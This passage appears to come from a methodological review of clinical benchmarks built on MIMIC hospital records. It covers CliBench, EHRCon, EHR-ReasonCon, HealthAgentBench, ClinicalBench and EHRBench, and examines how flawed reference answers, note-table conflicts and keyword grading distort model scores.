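Ma and colleagues argue that their answer key represents the "collective knowledge" of many clinicians because specialists in each department made the recorded decisions. CliBench's diagnosis test alone contains 2,837 codes. A small panel of doctors could not judge all of them well, and a large panel would be expensive. Ma and colleagues accept that the record contains errors, but consider it the best source of labels available.

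This is a strong argument for using the record when nothing else exists at the same scale, but whether the record is correct depends on the question. It is correct almost by definition when the question is what the hospital did, as in many EHRSQL questions. It is fairly reliable for a patient's main diagnosis, which doctors usually reach after days of tests, and less reliable for secondary diagnoses, because bills omit some and list others that the available text does not support.

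The argument is weakest for orders. A recorded order shows what a doctor did, but it isn't evidence that another choice would have been worse. Suppose a patient arrives with pneumonia and the doctor prescribes ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Guidelines also accept levofloxacin alone for many such patients. CliBench would score a model that chose levofloxacin as follows:

| Level | Doctor's drugs | Model's drug | Result |
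|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-infectives | Anti-infectives | Right |
| 2 | Antibacterials | Antibacterials | Right |
| 3 | Cephalosporins and related drugs; macrolides and related drugs | Quinolones | Wrong |
| 4 | Third-generation cephalosporins; macrolides | Fluoroquinolones | Wrong |

The model's choice is medically acceptable but scores nothing at the two finer levels. A model can also gain points for repeating a doctor's mistake, such as ordering an unnecessary test or a drug the patient should not have had, and lose points for avoiding it. Benchmarks that infer which drugs treat which diseases from coded events have a similar weakness.

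Hospital habits have the same effect. The average patient in CliBench has 18 drugs in the first set of prescriptions, and some of these are probably routine, such as painkillers to take if needed. A model that has learned the Boston hospital's routines could outscore a model with better medical judgment.

These problems matter less when a benchmark finds large differences between models, because the faults in the key affect every model. Ma and colleagues warn against treating subtle differences in score as evidence that one model is better. Finding out how often a model's unmatched orders were reasonable would require clinicians to review them without knowing which orders came from the record. Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid that expense, but a random sample of a few hundred orders would be enough for an estimate.

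## Checking notes against tables: EHRCon and later work

CliBench takes its answers from tables, while much of what the model reads comes from notes. Hospital staff often record the same fact in both places. For example, the laboratory system stores a white cell count, and a doctor copies it into a progress note. The two entries can disagree if the doctor mistypes the number, pastes in an old list or writes down the wrong day. A benchmark that takes its questions from one source and its answers from the other will include these conflicts.

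A patient's discharge summary might list 25 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, while the prescriptions table lists 50 mg. If the benchmark builder gives the model the summary but takes the reference answer from the table, a model that reads the summary correctly is marked wrong. Nobody can tell from these two entries which dose is right, because the doctor may have halved the dose during the stay or copied an old dose into the summary.

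*DrugEHRQA* (2022) is a set of questions about drugs, each with one answer from the tables and another from the notes. Some pairs of answers agree, some conflict, and in some each answer adds a detail the other lacks. Benchmarks that keep only one answer per question probably contain such conflicts too, but their users can't see them.

A builder who finds a conflict can drop the question, but this excludes patients with inconsistent records, who may have had the longest and most complicated stays. Accepting both answers may give credit for a wrong one. Naming the source in the question ("What dose does the discharge summary list?") makes the answer definite, but the question is then about the document, not what the patient received. A builder can also keep the conflict and ask the model to reconcile the sources, as CliniCARE-Bench does.

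### How EHRCon links notes to tables

In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how often notes and tables disagree. They used MIMIC-III because MIMIC-IV has no physician or nursing notes, and the dates have been removed from the notes it does have. They drew 105 notes at random: 38 discharge summaries, 33 physician notes and 34 nursing notes. An emergency physician, a nurse and a records technician helped write the labelling instructions, and the researchers labelled the notes themselves.

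EHRCon excludes passages about earlier illnesses and future plans, which the tables for the stay don't cover. It contains 3,011 labeled statements with a number, such as "WBC 10.0" (a white blood cell count), and 1,090 that report an event without one, such as "Vancomycin was started." The main dataset leaves out descriptions such as "BP was stable" because a table might record stable blood pressure as "stable", as "normal" or as a series of numbers.

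For each statement, a search tool suggested matching database items. It handled abbreviations and brand names, so a search for Tylenol also found acetaminophen. The annotator picked the right items, wrote an SQL query with the value, unit and time from the note, and ran it. If the query returned a row, the statement was consistent.

If the query returned nothing, the annotator removed the conditions one at a time to find which one did not match. In one example, a note gives a heart rate of 167 on February 2, but the table has that value on February 6. The query finds the row once the annotator removes the date, so the note and the table disagree on the date.

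The result depends heavily on which records count as a match:

| Time given in the note | Records that count |
|---|---|
| Exact date or time | Only that date or time |
| In words, such as "on admission" | From one day before to one day after |
| None, in a discharge summary | The whole hospital stay |
| None, in a physician or nursing note | From one day before the note's date to one day after |

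The first rule is strict and the third is loose. If a summary gives a heart rate of 80 without a date, the tables for almost any long stay will contain a matching row, so a wrong number could easily count as consistent.

Fact-checking datasets usually label a claim as supported or refuted, which treats the evidence as true. Kwon and colleagues used "consistent" and "inconsistent" instead because either the note or the table can be wrong.

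### How often the sources disagreed

Of the 4,101 statements, 1,168 (28%) were inconsistent with the tables. The share was 38% in discharge summaries, 20% in physician notes and 21% in nursing notes. Doctors write discharge summaries in hindsight, which may explain the difference. The higher rate in discharge summaries matters for benchmarks built on MIMIC-IV, which rely heavily on them.

These figures do not measure the error rate of the hospital's records. About 56% of the discrepancies involve time, and in 58% of those the note and the table are one hour apart, possibly because of the hospital's software, so one-hour gaps make up about a third of all discrepancies. If the annotators had tolerated these gaps, and nothing else was wrong with those statements, the inconsistent share would have been about 19%. A one-hour gap would not affect a question about the highest creatinine of the stay,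 but it could change the answer to a question about the last potassium before an operation. Kwon and colleagues also warn that de-identification may have introduced conflicts absent from the original records.

Four annotators cross-checked 20 notes. They agreed well on the labels. When two annotators had found the same statement, they gave it the same label 93.8% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85 if each annotator used "inconsistent" as often as it appears in the final labels. They agreed somewhat less on which parts of a note to check, and their lists of statements matched with an F1 of 0.880.

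Language models had the same difficulty, but to a greater degree. The researchers' own program, CheckEHR, running on GPT-3.5, found and correctly labelled 61% of the statements. When it found a statement that the annotators had also marked, its label was right 86% of the time.

### Harder checks in EHR-ReasonCon

EHRCon mostly asks whether a number or an event in the note also appears in a table. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, built a second dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, for statements that need interpretation. It also has 105 MIMIC-III notes, with the same mix of types and the same average lengths, but it has almost twice as many statements (8,042), linked to 14 tables. These examples show the kind of work involved:

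| Statement in the note | What the annotator checks |
|---|---|
| Anemia on admission | Whether hemoglobin was low enough for anemia between the day before admission and the day after |
| No fever on hospital days 3 to 5, then fever on day 6 | Temperatures on all four days, after converting the day numbers to dates |
| A sputum culture grew *Streptococcus* sensitive to a named antibiotic | The specimen, the organism and the sensitivity result for that drug |
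| Chem-7, a blood test panel | Each of the seven results in the panel |

Often the time itself has to be inferred. For "three days after surgery", the annotator finds the date of the operation and counts forward.

An inconsistent label can mean either that a table contradicts the note (51.3% of discrepancies) or that no table has the information (48.7%). Missing information is most common in nursing notes (57.5%), probably because much of what nurses observe has no field in the tables. A missing row does not prove that the event never happened. If a benchmark takes its answers from the tables, the correct reply in these cases is to abstain, even though the note contains an answer.

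Some mismatches also come from billing. The annotators compared the list of discharge diagnoses only with the billing codes, so a real diagnosis that the hospital did not bill for counts as inconsistent.

| Note type | EHRCon: inconsistent | EHR-ReasonCon: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
| Physician notes | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
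| Nursing notes | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |
| All | 1,168 of 4,101 (28%) | 2,195 of 8,042 (27%) |

A radiation oncologist, a general surgeon, a trainee anesthetist and a records technician helped to write the labelling rules. Eight annotators who knew hospital record systems then labelled the notes, with two working independently on each note. The annotators settled their differences and asked physicians about difficult clinical questions. Finally, an independent reviewer went through all 105 notes.

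Before settling their differences, the two members of each pair gave the same label to 88.8% of the statements they had both found. Under the same assumption as before, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72, compared with 0.85 for EHRCon. Agreement was probably lower mainly because the statements were harder, although the EHRCon figure comes from only 20 notes.

### "No rash" and the limits of a reference answer

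People disagree about matches because even a simple phrase can fit more than one table item. For the words "No rash" in one note, the annotators chose the item "Rash" with the value "None", while a program chose "Skin integrity" with the value "intact". Both matches are sensible, and here both lead to the label "consistent".

Suppose the same patient also had a surgical wound, and a nurse had charted the skin as "not intact". The annotators would still find "Rash: None" and call the statement consistent. A program that looked only at skin integrity could call it inconsistent, although the patient had no rash. The label therefore depends on which table item the reader considers equivalent to the phrase, and the database has no rule for choosing that item.

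Kwon and colleagues therefore score programs in two ways, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Under "Harsh" scoring, a program's label must match the reference label. Under "Lenient" scoring, the judge also accepts a different label if the program's reasons are sound. In one example from the judge's instructions, the note mentions the right wrist and the table has the right arm. The reference label is "consistent", but the judge should also accept "inconsistent", because a wrist and an arm are different body parts.

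To check the judge, the researchers reviewed 300 of its Harsh verdicts and agreed with 99.46%. Four practitioners reviewed 200 Lenient verdicts and agreed with 95.35% on average. The practitioners' review form included the judge's reasoning. People who read a plausible explanation first are more likely to accept the verdict, so the 95.35% figure may be too high.

The researchers also built a program, EHR-Inspector, which splits the note into parts, lists the statements to check and searches the hospital's tables with the tools the annotators used. The table compares it with CheckEHR when both use Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

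| Note type | CheckEHR, Lenient | EHR-Inspector, Lenient | EHR-Inspector, Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 48.8 / 65.1 | 77.4 / 71.7 | 69.3 / 62.8 |
| Physician notes | 28.1 / 35.9 | 79.6 / 71.8 | 73.1 / 66.1 |
| Nursing notes | 38.1 / 64.5 | 72.5 / 71.6 | 65.3 / 62.6 |

EHR-Inspector's results shift by 6 to 9 points depending on the scoring rule. Two programs whose scores differ by less than that could rank in either order, depending on how each handles debatable statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

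Stopping the search too early was the most common error in all four models tested with EHR-Inspector. This is a particular problem for missing evidence, because a program can conclude that a row is absent only after looking everywhere it might be. The models also benefited from already knowing MIMIC. When the researchers renamed the tables and columns, Lenient F1 fell from 74.4 to 69.7.

### Planted errors: HealthAgentBench

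Another way to test an auditor is to deliberately put errors into the data. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in eight of its 75 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a problem in many steps. A program altered eight tables from MIMIC-IV's small public demonstration version. It added impossible values (such as a dose with its decimal point moved), conflicting or duplicate records, and demographic details that contradict the rest of the patient's record. The agent gets no notes and has an hour to search more than 800,000 rows and list the faulty ones.

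Each of the four sets of errors appears in two tasks, a standard version whose instructions name the type of error and a hard version whose instructions call only for a general audit. The largest set has 69 planted errors, some of which affect several rows. To pass, an agent must flag at least one row of every planted error, and at least 10% of the rows it flags must be genuine errors.

The precision requirement is low because the original data may already contain errors. A flagged row that nobody altered could be a false alarm or a real mistake by the hospital. Liu and colleagues give credit for real errors they have reviewed, but an agent can pass without finding them.

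| Agent | Tasks passed, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 |

Each agent tried each task once, so a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence. The all-or-nothing rule also gives no credit for partial success. On the standard task with all 69 errors, Claude Opus 5.5 found every one, and 79% of the 156 rows it flagged were errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed the task after finding 58 of the 69 errors with 80% precision. Ten of the 11 errors it missed were prescriptions with a shifted decimal point.

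Planted errors give a reliable measure of recall because the builder knows where each one is. But that recall applies only to the kinds of error the builder thought of, which don't include a one-hour gap between a note and a table or a nurse's observation with no matching row. Planted errors also can't show how often real records are wrong, because the builder chose how many to plant.

EHRCon and EHR-ReasonCon contain the conflicts that occur in actual notes, so they roughly show how common each kind is, at least in one hospital's de-identified records. Their scores measure agreement with the annotators, and the labels do not show which source was right. The labels also miss errors that appear in both the note and the tables. If a nurse charts a weight of 170 kg for a 70 kg patient and the doctor copies it into a note, the two sources agree. An agent that compared this weight with the patient's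 others might notice the mistake.

A builder could combine the two methods by taking statements that annotators had marked consistent and changing a value in either the note or the table. The notes would be real and the builder would know where each new conflict was, but the builder would still be choosing which kinds of error to test.

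## Reference answers extracted from notes by rules: ClinicalBench

People read every note to label EHRCon and EHR-ReasonCon. A builder can avoid that work by using an NLP pipeline to turn the notes into coded facts, then making the questions and reference answers from those facts. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician at the University of Central Florida, built *ClinicalBench* this way. In an audit reported in the May 2026 paper, more than half of the reference answers checked were defective. Several unrelated medical benchmarks have the same name.

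ClinicalBench has 400 questions about 43 MIMIC-IV patients, whom Stinard chose for convenience. Two hospital stays are included for 32 of the patients and one for the other 11. Half of the questions depend on assertion status, such as whether the patient has a disease or only a relative does. The other half depend on time, such as whether a condition is still active or which drugs changed between two stays. A language model wrote the first draft of the reference answers from the pipeline's output, and no physician reviewed that draft.

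Stinard made the benchmark to test EpiKG, a system that stores the facts from a patient's notes, each with its assertion status, as a network. EpiKG uses the type of question to select which facts to pass to a language model.

### How the rules label a sentence

The pipeline's assertion classifier gives each medical term one of seven labels. It finds the label with 122 hand-written patterns, called triggers:

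| Label | Patterns | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 32 | "likely" |
| Absent | 31 | "denies" |
| Present | 27 | "confirmed" |
| Hypothetical | 11 | "risk of" |
| Family history | 8 | "maternal history" |
| Conditional | 7 | "if" |
| Historical | 6 | "history of" |

The patterns extend ConText, the algorithm that medspaCy also uses. *ContextD* (Afzal, Pons and colleagues, 2014) adapts ConText to Dutch and describes its steps. The program first marks each term by default as a condition that is present, recent and the patient's own. It then searches the sentence for triggers. A trigger such as "denies" changes the default for every term between it and the end of the sentence, unless a termination word such as "but" comes first. Some triggers apply to the terms before them, as in "infection is ruled out". A separate list holds phrases that only look like triggers, such as "no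 change".

Take an invented line from a note:

> Denies chest pain, mother had breast cancer, if febrile, start antibiotics.

A doctor reads this as no chest pain, a mother with cancer, and a plan that depends on fever. ConText's default rule applies "denies" and "mother" each to everything after it, and three triggers apply to fever. ConText stores negation, time and person separately, so it would record the breast cancer as both a relative's and absent. ClinicalBench allows only one of its seven labels per term, so another rule has to choose the label.

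Afzal and colleagues found that the default scope was too long for family doctors' notes, which are often ungrammatical. For those notes they made commas and semicolons end a trigger's scope, and cut the scope to six words. The table shows the effect of the comma rule on the invented line:

| Term | Correct label | Scope runs to the end of the sentence | Scope ends at a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Absent | Absent | Absent |
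| Breast cancer | Family history | Absent or family history | Family history |
| Fever | Conditional | Absent, family history or conditional | Conditional |
| Antibiotics | Conditional | Absent, family history or conditional | Present |

The comma rule corrects the labels for the cancer and the fever but makes the label for the antibiotics wrong. The comma after "febrile" separates "antibiotics" from "if", so the antibiotics keep the default label, and the reference answer to a question about the patient's current drugs would wrongly include them. The six-word limit alone would not help, because "breast cancer" is within six words of "denies".

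### Why a good classifier gave bad answers

Rules of this kind often score well. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses*, a systematic review from 2023, reports an average F1 of about 90%, though the rules need handmade word lists and often have to be adjusted for each use. Scores differ widely between labels. In the Dutch notes, ContextD's F1 was 87% to 93% for negation and 99% to 100% for whose condition it was, depending on the type of document. For past conditions it was 26% to 54%, and for hypothetical ones 13% to 44%.

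Stinard tested the ClinicalBench classifier on 189 terms, labelling them by hand without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier was right on 169 (89.4%). Its F1 for negation was 97.0%. It did worst on "possible". Half of the terms it gave that label should have had a different one, usually because a hedging word appeared near a condition that the doctor did not doubt.

The "historical" label had an F1 of 96.6%, but 63% of the audited reference answers about past conditions were defective, so many of the errors probably arise after the labelling. ConText calls a condition historical if it began more than two weeks ago, whether or not it has ended. ClinicalBench defines the label as previously true and not necessarily current, but its reference answers treat historical conditions as resolved. A patient with a "history of heart failure" usually still has heart failure, because the disease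 is chronic.

The choice of questions also makes the classifier's mistakes more common in the benchmark than across all the terms in the notes. Most terms are labeled present, but much of the benchmark asks about conditions that are absent, possible or past. Suppose 885 of 1,000 terms are present and 115 are not, and the classifier correctly labels 98% of the first group and all of the second. Its accuracy is 98.2%, but about 18 of the 133 terms it labels absent, possible or past are actually present. More than one in eight of the terms a builder would use for these questions is therefore mislabeled.

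### What the audit found

Stinard audited 120 of the 400 questions. Each came with two answers from Claude Opus 4.6, one written without the patient's record and one with EpiKG's help, unlabeled and in random order. Stinard had the discharge summaries at hand and rated the reference answer, the model's answer, the fairness of the automatic score, and the safety and usefulness of the model's answer.

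The audit has 241 records because Stinard rated each answer separately, and one of them twice. The reference answer was fully correct in 44% of records and defective in the other 56%. It was wrong in 29.5%, needed revision in 19.5%, and was otherwise not fully correct in 7%. Of the 120 questions, 78 (65%) had a problem. The 56% and 65% figures probably differ because Stinard sometimes rated the same reference answer differently the second time it appeared.

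*ClinicalBench* reports how many questions from each category went into the audit, but not how Stinard picked them:

| Category | Questions in the benchmark | Questions audited | Defective reference answers (share of records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between stays | 30 | 15 | 100% |
| Past conditions | 50 | 15 | 63% |
| Uncertainty | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Current state | 50 | 15 | 57% |
| Negation | 110 | 5 | 50% |
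| Order of events | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Conditional statements | 20 | 10 | 45% |
| Duration | 30 | 10 | 35% |
| Family history | 30 | 10 | 30% |

Negation makes up more than a quarter of the benchmark but only 4% of the audit. Weighting each category by its size in the benchmark gives a defect rate of about 54%, close to the published 56%. But that estimate depends heavily on five negation questions. If 20% of the negation answers were defective instead of 50%, the overall rate would be about 46%.

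Stinard traced the faulty questions to five causes:

| Cause | Questions | Share of the 78 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion errors | 28 | 36% | "History of heart failure" becomes heart failure that has resolved |
| Inverted truth | 16 | 21% | The answer denies pitting edema (swelling that holds a dent), but the examination found it on both sides |
| Non-clinical terms | 11 | 14% | The section heading "Allergies" becomes a disease |
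| Wrong medication lists | 10 | 13% | Heparin given in the hospital counts as a drug the patient went home with |
| Invented time relations | 8 | 10% | The answer puts two conditions from one stay in an order that the chart doesn't support |

These causes cover 73 of the 78 questions, and the paper gives none for the other five.

The assertion errors come in several forms. In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", the doctor is certain about the swelling but not its cause. The reference answer marks the swelling itself as uncertain. In another case, the pipeline attributed a patient's atrial fibrillation to a relative.

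The reverse mistake also occurs in eight questions, where the source is the Family History section but the reference answer attributes the disease to the patient. They include three questions about colon cancer, two about breast cancer and two about lung cancer. Stinard found these eight separately, after the audit. Seven are in the current-state category, so a builder who checked only the family-history questions would have missed those seven.

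The pipeline extracted a fever from standard discharge advice such as "call if fever >101", and it extracted a urinary catheter as a diagnosis. The 189-term test measures little of this kind of error with non-clinical terms, because it checks only the classifier's labels, and none of the seven is for text that isn't a medical condition.

Scoring against an answer key with this many faults also penalizes good answers. Stinard judged the model's answer correct in 59% of the cases where the reference answer was defective.

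### What was corrected and what remains provisional

The 56% figure applies to a version that Stinard had already partly corrected. After a pilot review of 30 questions, Stinard corrected 54 answers with the worst errors, so the corrections must have extended beyond the pilot. The corrections raised the models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

All published scores use this second version. The 120-question audit led to a plan for a third version, which keeps 45 of the questions unchanged, gives 55 a new reference answer and replaces 20 with new questions. Stinard had drafted 46 of the 55 new answers by May 2026 but applied none of them. The other 280 questions have had no full review. If the defect rates in the table also hold for these, about 150 of their reference answers are faulty.

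Stinard kept the second version as the public test set because changing the answers would have meant scoring every model again. The set still contains the eight family-history errors, but users can see the problem because the questions, both versions of the answers, the models' replies and the physicians' ratings are all public.

### One author in several roles

Stinard designed the benchmark, built the system it tests, generated the reference answers and carried out the first audit. Stinard also founded a startup that is exploring uses of EpiKG's technology. The paper discloses all of this. Hiding which version produced each answer gives limited protection against bias, since EpiKG's answers have a more regular structure and Stinard could probably recognize them.

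The reference answers and EpiKG seem to depend on the same extraction of the notes, so if the extraction is wrong, the system can repeat the mistake and still match the answer key. The results on questions about changes between stays fit this explanation. Stinard audited 15 of these questions and judged none of EpiKG's answers fully correct, although the automatic grader had marked them all correct. Every reference answer in that category mixed up hospital orders with discharge drugs. Stinard therefore left the category out of the main automatic comparison, along with the eight family-history errors, which leaves 362 questions.

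The automatic grader also has faults, because it only looks for keywords. On questions about uncertainty, family history and conditional statements, it ignores the reference answer. For example, it marks any reply containing "if" as correct on a conditional question. On a current-state question, the reply that a condition is "not found in current records" gets credit for containing "current", even when the reference answer is that the condition is active. One program in the study refused more than 98% of the questions and still scored 27.2%, because its standard refusal began with "No", which matched the negation keywords.

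The keyword grader also counts "cannot determine" as wrong, though this is often the only honest answer in the comparison version, where the model receives no patient record. Stinard warns that this rule favours EpiKG. Stinard therefore treats the keyword scores as a way to reproduce results, not as a measure of clinical correctness.

### From 39.5 points to 22.0

Two physicians from outside the project, Cindy Hird and Shaheera Nadeem, rated both versions' answers to 50 questions, 100 answers in all, without knowing which version had produced each one. Hird has more than 20 years of experience, and Nadeem is a resident. The table shows how much EpiKG appeared to help under different graders. Each percentage is the share of answers counted as correct, which means fully correct for the physicians and fully or partly correct for Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

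| Grader | Questions | Model without the record | Model with EpiKG | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 362 | 22.9% | 62.4% | +39.5 |
| Stinard, first audit | 120 | 27.5% | 62.5% | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 400 | 28.5% | 57.0% | +28.5 |
| Stinard | 50 | 28% | 64% | +36 |
| Hird | 50 | 24% | 54% | +30 |
| Nadeem | 50 | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| At least two of the three physicians | 50 | 40% | 64% | +24 |
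| Hird and Nadeem both | 50 | 24% | 46% | +22 |
| Hird or Nadeem | 50 | 64% | 74% | +10 |

The paper's main result is a 22.0-point gain for EpiKG (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 31.5), counting an answer as correct only if both outside physicians accepted it. On 15 questions only the EpiKG answer passed, and on 4 only the other answer did. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

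The size of the gain depends on how the two physicians' opinions are combined. It is 22 points if both must agree and 10 if either is enough. In April 2026, after the data were in and an outside reviewer had objected to one person filling so many roles, Stinard made the 22-point gain the main result. It had been a side result, and it is smaller than the number it replaced, which makes a self-serving choice less likely. If partly correct answers also count, the gain by majority of three physicians is 12 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 50 questions.

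The keyword grader cannot account for the whole drop from 39.5 to 22.0, because the two figures cover different questions. A fairer comparison uses the 120 audited questions, on which keyword grading gives a gain of 44.2 points and Stinard's own ratings give 35.0. The answers the physicians rated also seem to come from an easier version of the test, in which EpiKG was told each question's category. Keyword grading gives a gain of 43.1 points on that version.

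All of these gains are over a model without access to the patient's record. EpiKG's advantage almost disappears against a model given all of the patient's notes. Under keyword grading on all 400 questions, the model with the full notes scored 59.2%, and EpiKG scored 60.2% when it had to work out the category itself. No physician compared these two versions, and a newer model than Claude Opus 4.6 might make better use of the full notes.

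### What a kappa of 0.413 means

*ClinicalBench* uses Fleiss' kappa for three raters. It corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, but averages the observed agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates the chance agreement from the pooled ratings.

Stinard judged 46 of the 100 answers correct, Hird 39 and Nadeem 65. That is half of the 300 ratings, so two raters who guessed at that rate would agree 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.413 then implies an observed agreement of 0.5 + 0.413 × 0.5, or about 71%. With three raters making yes-or-no judgments, this means that all three agreed on 56 answers and split two to one on the other 44.

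Much of the disagreement comes from different standards. The published totals imply that Hird and Nadeem gave the same verdict on 66 answers, that Nadeem alone accepted 30, and that Hird alone accepted 4. Nadeem rated only 10 answers "partially correct", compared with 22 for Stinard and 29 for Hird, and so accepted as correct many borderline answers that the senior doctors marked down. The physicians had planned to practise on ten items together but received written instructions instead. A practice round might have narrowed the gap.

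Nadeem, the only rater the paper describes as having no earlier relationship with Stinard, found almost no benefit from EpiKG. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because Nadeem, a resident, accepted 64% of the answers written without a patient record, which left little room for improvement. With 50 questions, the study also could not detect a gain much below 22 points from one rater's judgments alone.

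The outside physicians judged the reference answers more harshly than Stinard did, finding 61% to 64% of them defective, so the audit does not seem to have exaggerated the problem. It is less clear how closely the three agreed about individual reference answers. The paper's results section gives a kappa of 0.615, but according to an appendix, the agreement was never formally measured.

### Accurate items and wrong answers

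The extraction in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* looks far better than in ClinicalBench, with 92.2% to 99.8% of items correct depending on the section. Schwethelm and colleagues also used fixed rules, but mostly for simple text, and gave complicated sections to language models from 2025 and 2026. Their doctors judged 13,744 items and found only 56 that were invented or whose clinical meaning had changed. In ClinicalBench, a fifth of the faulty questions have answers that state the opposite of the chart.

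However, the doctors in Schwethelm and colleagues' audit checked whether each entry matched the note, while Stinard checked whether an answer about the patient was true, which requires several entries and some reasoning.

Errors in single entries add up when an answer needs many of them. The table compares how often a whole record would be right if errors were independent with how often the doctors found it right:

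| Section | Items per record | Accuracy per item | Whole record right, if errors were independent | Whole record right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past medical history | 12.5 | 95.2% | 54% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | 16.8 | 95.2% | 44% | 80.7% |
| Pertinent results | 2.6 | 92.2% | 81% | 89.5% |

The measured figures are higher because errors cluster. Long or confusing records tend to contain several errors, while most records contain none. Even so, more than a quarter of the histories have at least one error.

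A question about medication changes between two stays needs a complete list from each stay, and 84.8% of the discharge medication lists were completely right. If mistakes in the two lists are unrelated, both are right for only about 72% of patients (0.848²), and mistakes in comparing the lists could lower that figure further.

The comparison can then fail even if every entry is correct. Take an invented patient with these drugs:

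| List | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Discharge from the first stay | Metoprolol, lisinopril |
| Orders during the second stay | Metoprolol, heparin, vancomycin |
| Discharge from the second stay | Metoprolol, atorvastatin |

Comparing the two discharge lists shows that doctors stopped lisinopril and added atorvastatin. If the program instead uses the orders from the second stay, it reports heparin and vancomycin as the new drugs and misses atorvastatin. Checking each entry individually would not reveal this mistake, which caused the medication-list errors in ClinicalBench.

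A missing entry does similar harm. When a condition appears in an earlier stay but not in the latest one, EpiKG marks it as resolved. If a pipeline missed "diabetes" in the second summary, this rule would wrongly mark the patient's diabetes as resolved. Omissions were the most common error in MIMIC-Note-Extract, with 231 cases, about half of all errors.

Even the accuracy of single items depends on which items are counted. The doctors marked 24% of the discharge medication entries as ambiguous, often because the summary gave no strength for the drug. Schwethelm and colleagues excluded these entries and reported an accuracy of 97.2%. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 74%, but that would be too harsh, since one doctor routinely marked entries as ambiguous that the others approved.

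The doctors also didn't review the entries that came from rules alone, because rules are predictable and anyone can inspect them. Rules handled 99.1% of the allergy lists, so the 99.8% accuracy for allergies apparently applies only to the few lists that went to a language model. ClinicalBench's classifier is just as predictable, yet it repeated its error about "history of" wherever the phrase appeared. The risk of such repeated errors is smaller in MIMIC-Note-Extract, where a rule accepts an allergy list only if it is a single line that matches known terms, but checking a sample of those lists would have settled the matter with little work.

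### Why doctors agree less on a whole record

The two doctors agreed on 97.1% of discharge medication items but on the whole list in only 76.0% of records, a gap like the one seen earlier for past medical history. A record counts as agreement only if the doctors agree on every item in it, so agreement per record falls as lists get longer, even if the doctors are equally careful.

Schwethelm and colleagues correct per-item agreement for chance with Gwet's AC1, which suits checks where nearly everything is correct. For two raters and a yes-or-no judgment, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items accepted. The two clinicians in the earlier worked example, who each accepted 90 of 100 answers, had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44. Their AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88.

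The choice of statistic therefore matters when comparing audits, but it does not explain the difference in agreement between these two. When raters accept half of the items, as the three physicians did in ClinicalBench, both measures put chance agreement at 50%. The physicians agreed on about 71% of their paired judgments, while the doctors who checked MIMIC-Note-Extract agreed on 88.7% to 99.8% of items. The doctors had the easier task of checking whether an entry matched a sentence, whereas the physicians judged whether an answer about a patient was correct.

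## Questions generated from coded events and checked against a knowledge base: EHRBench

ClinicalBench's pipeline had to extract each patient's conditions from free text. A benchmark builder can avoid that step by starting from the coded entries in the database tables, where "insulin" and "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) are already separate items. However, the tables don't record which condition a drug was for.

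In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) had a medical language model propose these links and then check each one against a knowledge base, a database of general medical facts. They made 960,067 questions and presented the work at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. *EHR-R1* (2025) introduced a different benchmark with almost the same name, EHR-Bench, which has 42 tasks and also uses MIMIC-IV.

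The records come from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and PROMOTE, a private dataset from Emory Healthcare that is less likely to be in any model's training data. Xie and colleagues include only stays with at least five diagnoses and three treatments. They use only the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from these stays, so the questions contain no laboratory values or notes.

### The three tasks

| Task | What the model reads | What it must choose |
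|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Some diagnoses from a hospital stay | Another diagnosis from the same stay |
| Treatment | Some diagnoses from a hospital stay | A drug or procedure from the same stay |
| Prognosis | Some diagnoses or treatments from a stay | A diagnosis from the patient's next stay |

A model might have to infer chronic kidney disease from type 2 diabetes and diabetic nephropathy, or choose an anticoagulant for a patient with atrial fibrillation.

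These tasks are narrower than their names suggest. The diagnosis task asks a model to complete a list of billing codes, which are an imperfect record of what patients have. The prognosis task includes only people who came back to the same hospital system, and the next stay may be a week or several years later. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the later diagnosis doesn't have to be new. A patient may already have had it during the first stay, in which case the model is filling in a missing code rather than predicting a new diagnosis.

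Because the codes date from discharge, the scenario in a treatment question can include complications that appeared after the doctor chose the treatment. *MedJev* (2026), which also uses MIMIC-IV, avoids this by fixing a time for each prediction. It leaves out diagnoses timestamped at discharge when a model must predict from the first 24 hours.

### From three codes to a question

Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient who has three coded events: a diagnosis of hyperglycemia, a prescription for insulin, and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe). The three databases store such events differently, so a program first converts them to one format that gives each event a type, a plain description, a time and the original code.

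HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical language model with eight billion parameters, is given the list and proposes pairs of events that may be clinically connected. Here it proposes that insulin treats the hyperglycemia. It also picks two other events as background, such as the tracheostomy and a hemothorax (blood in the chest cavity). The background events must not repeat or paraphrase either event in the pair, because that could give away the answer.

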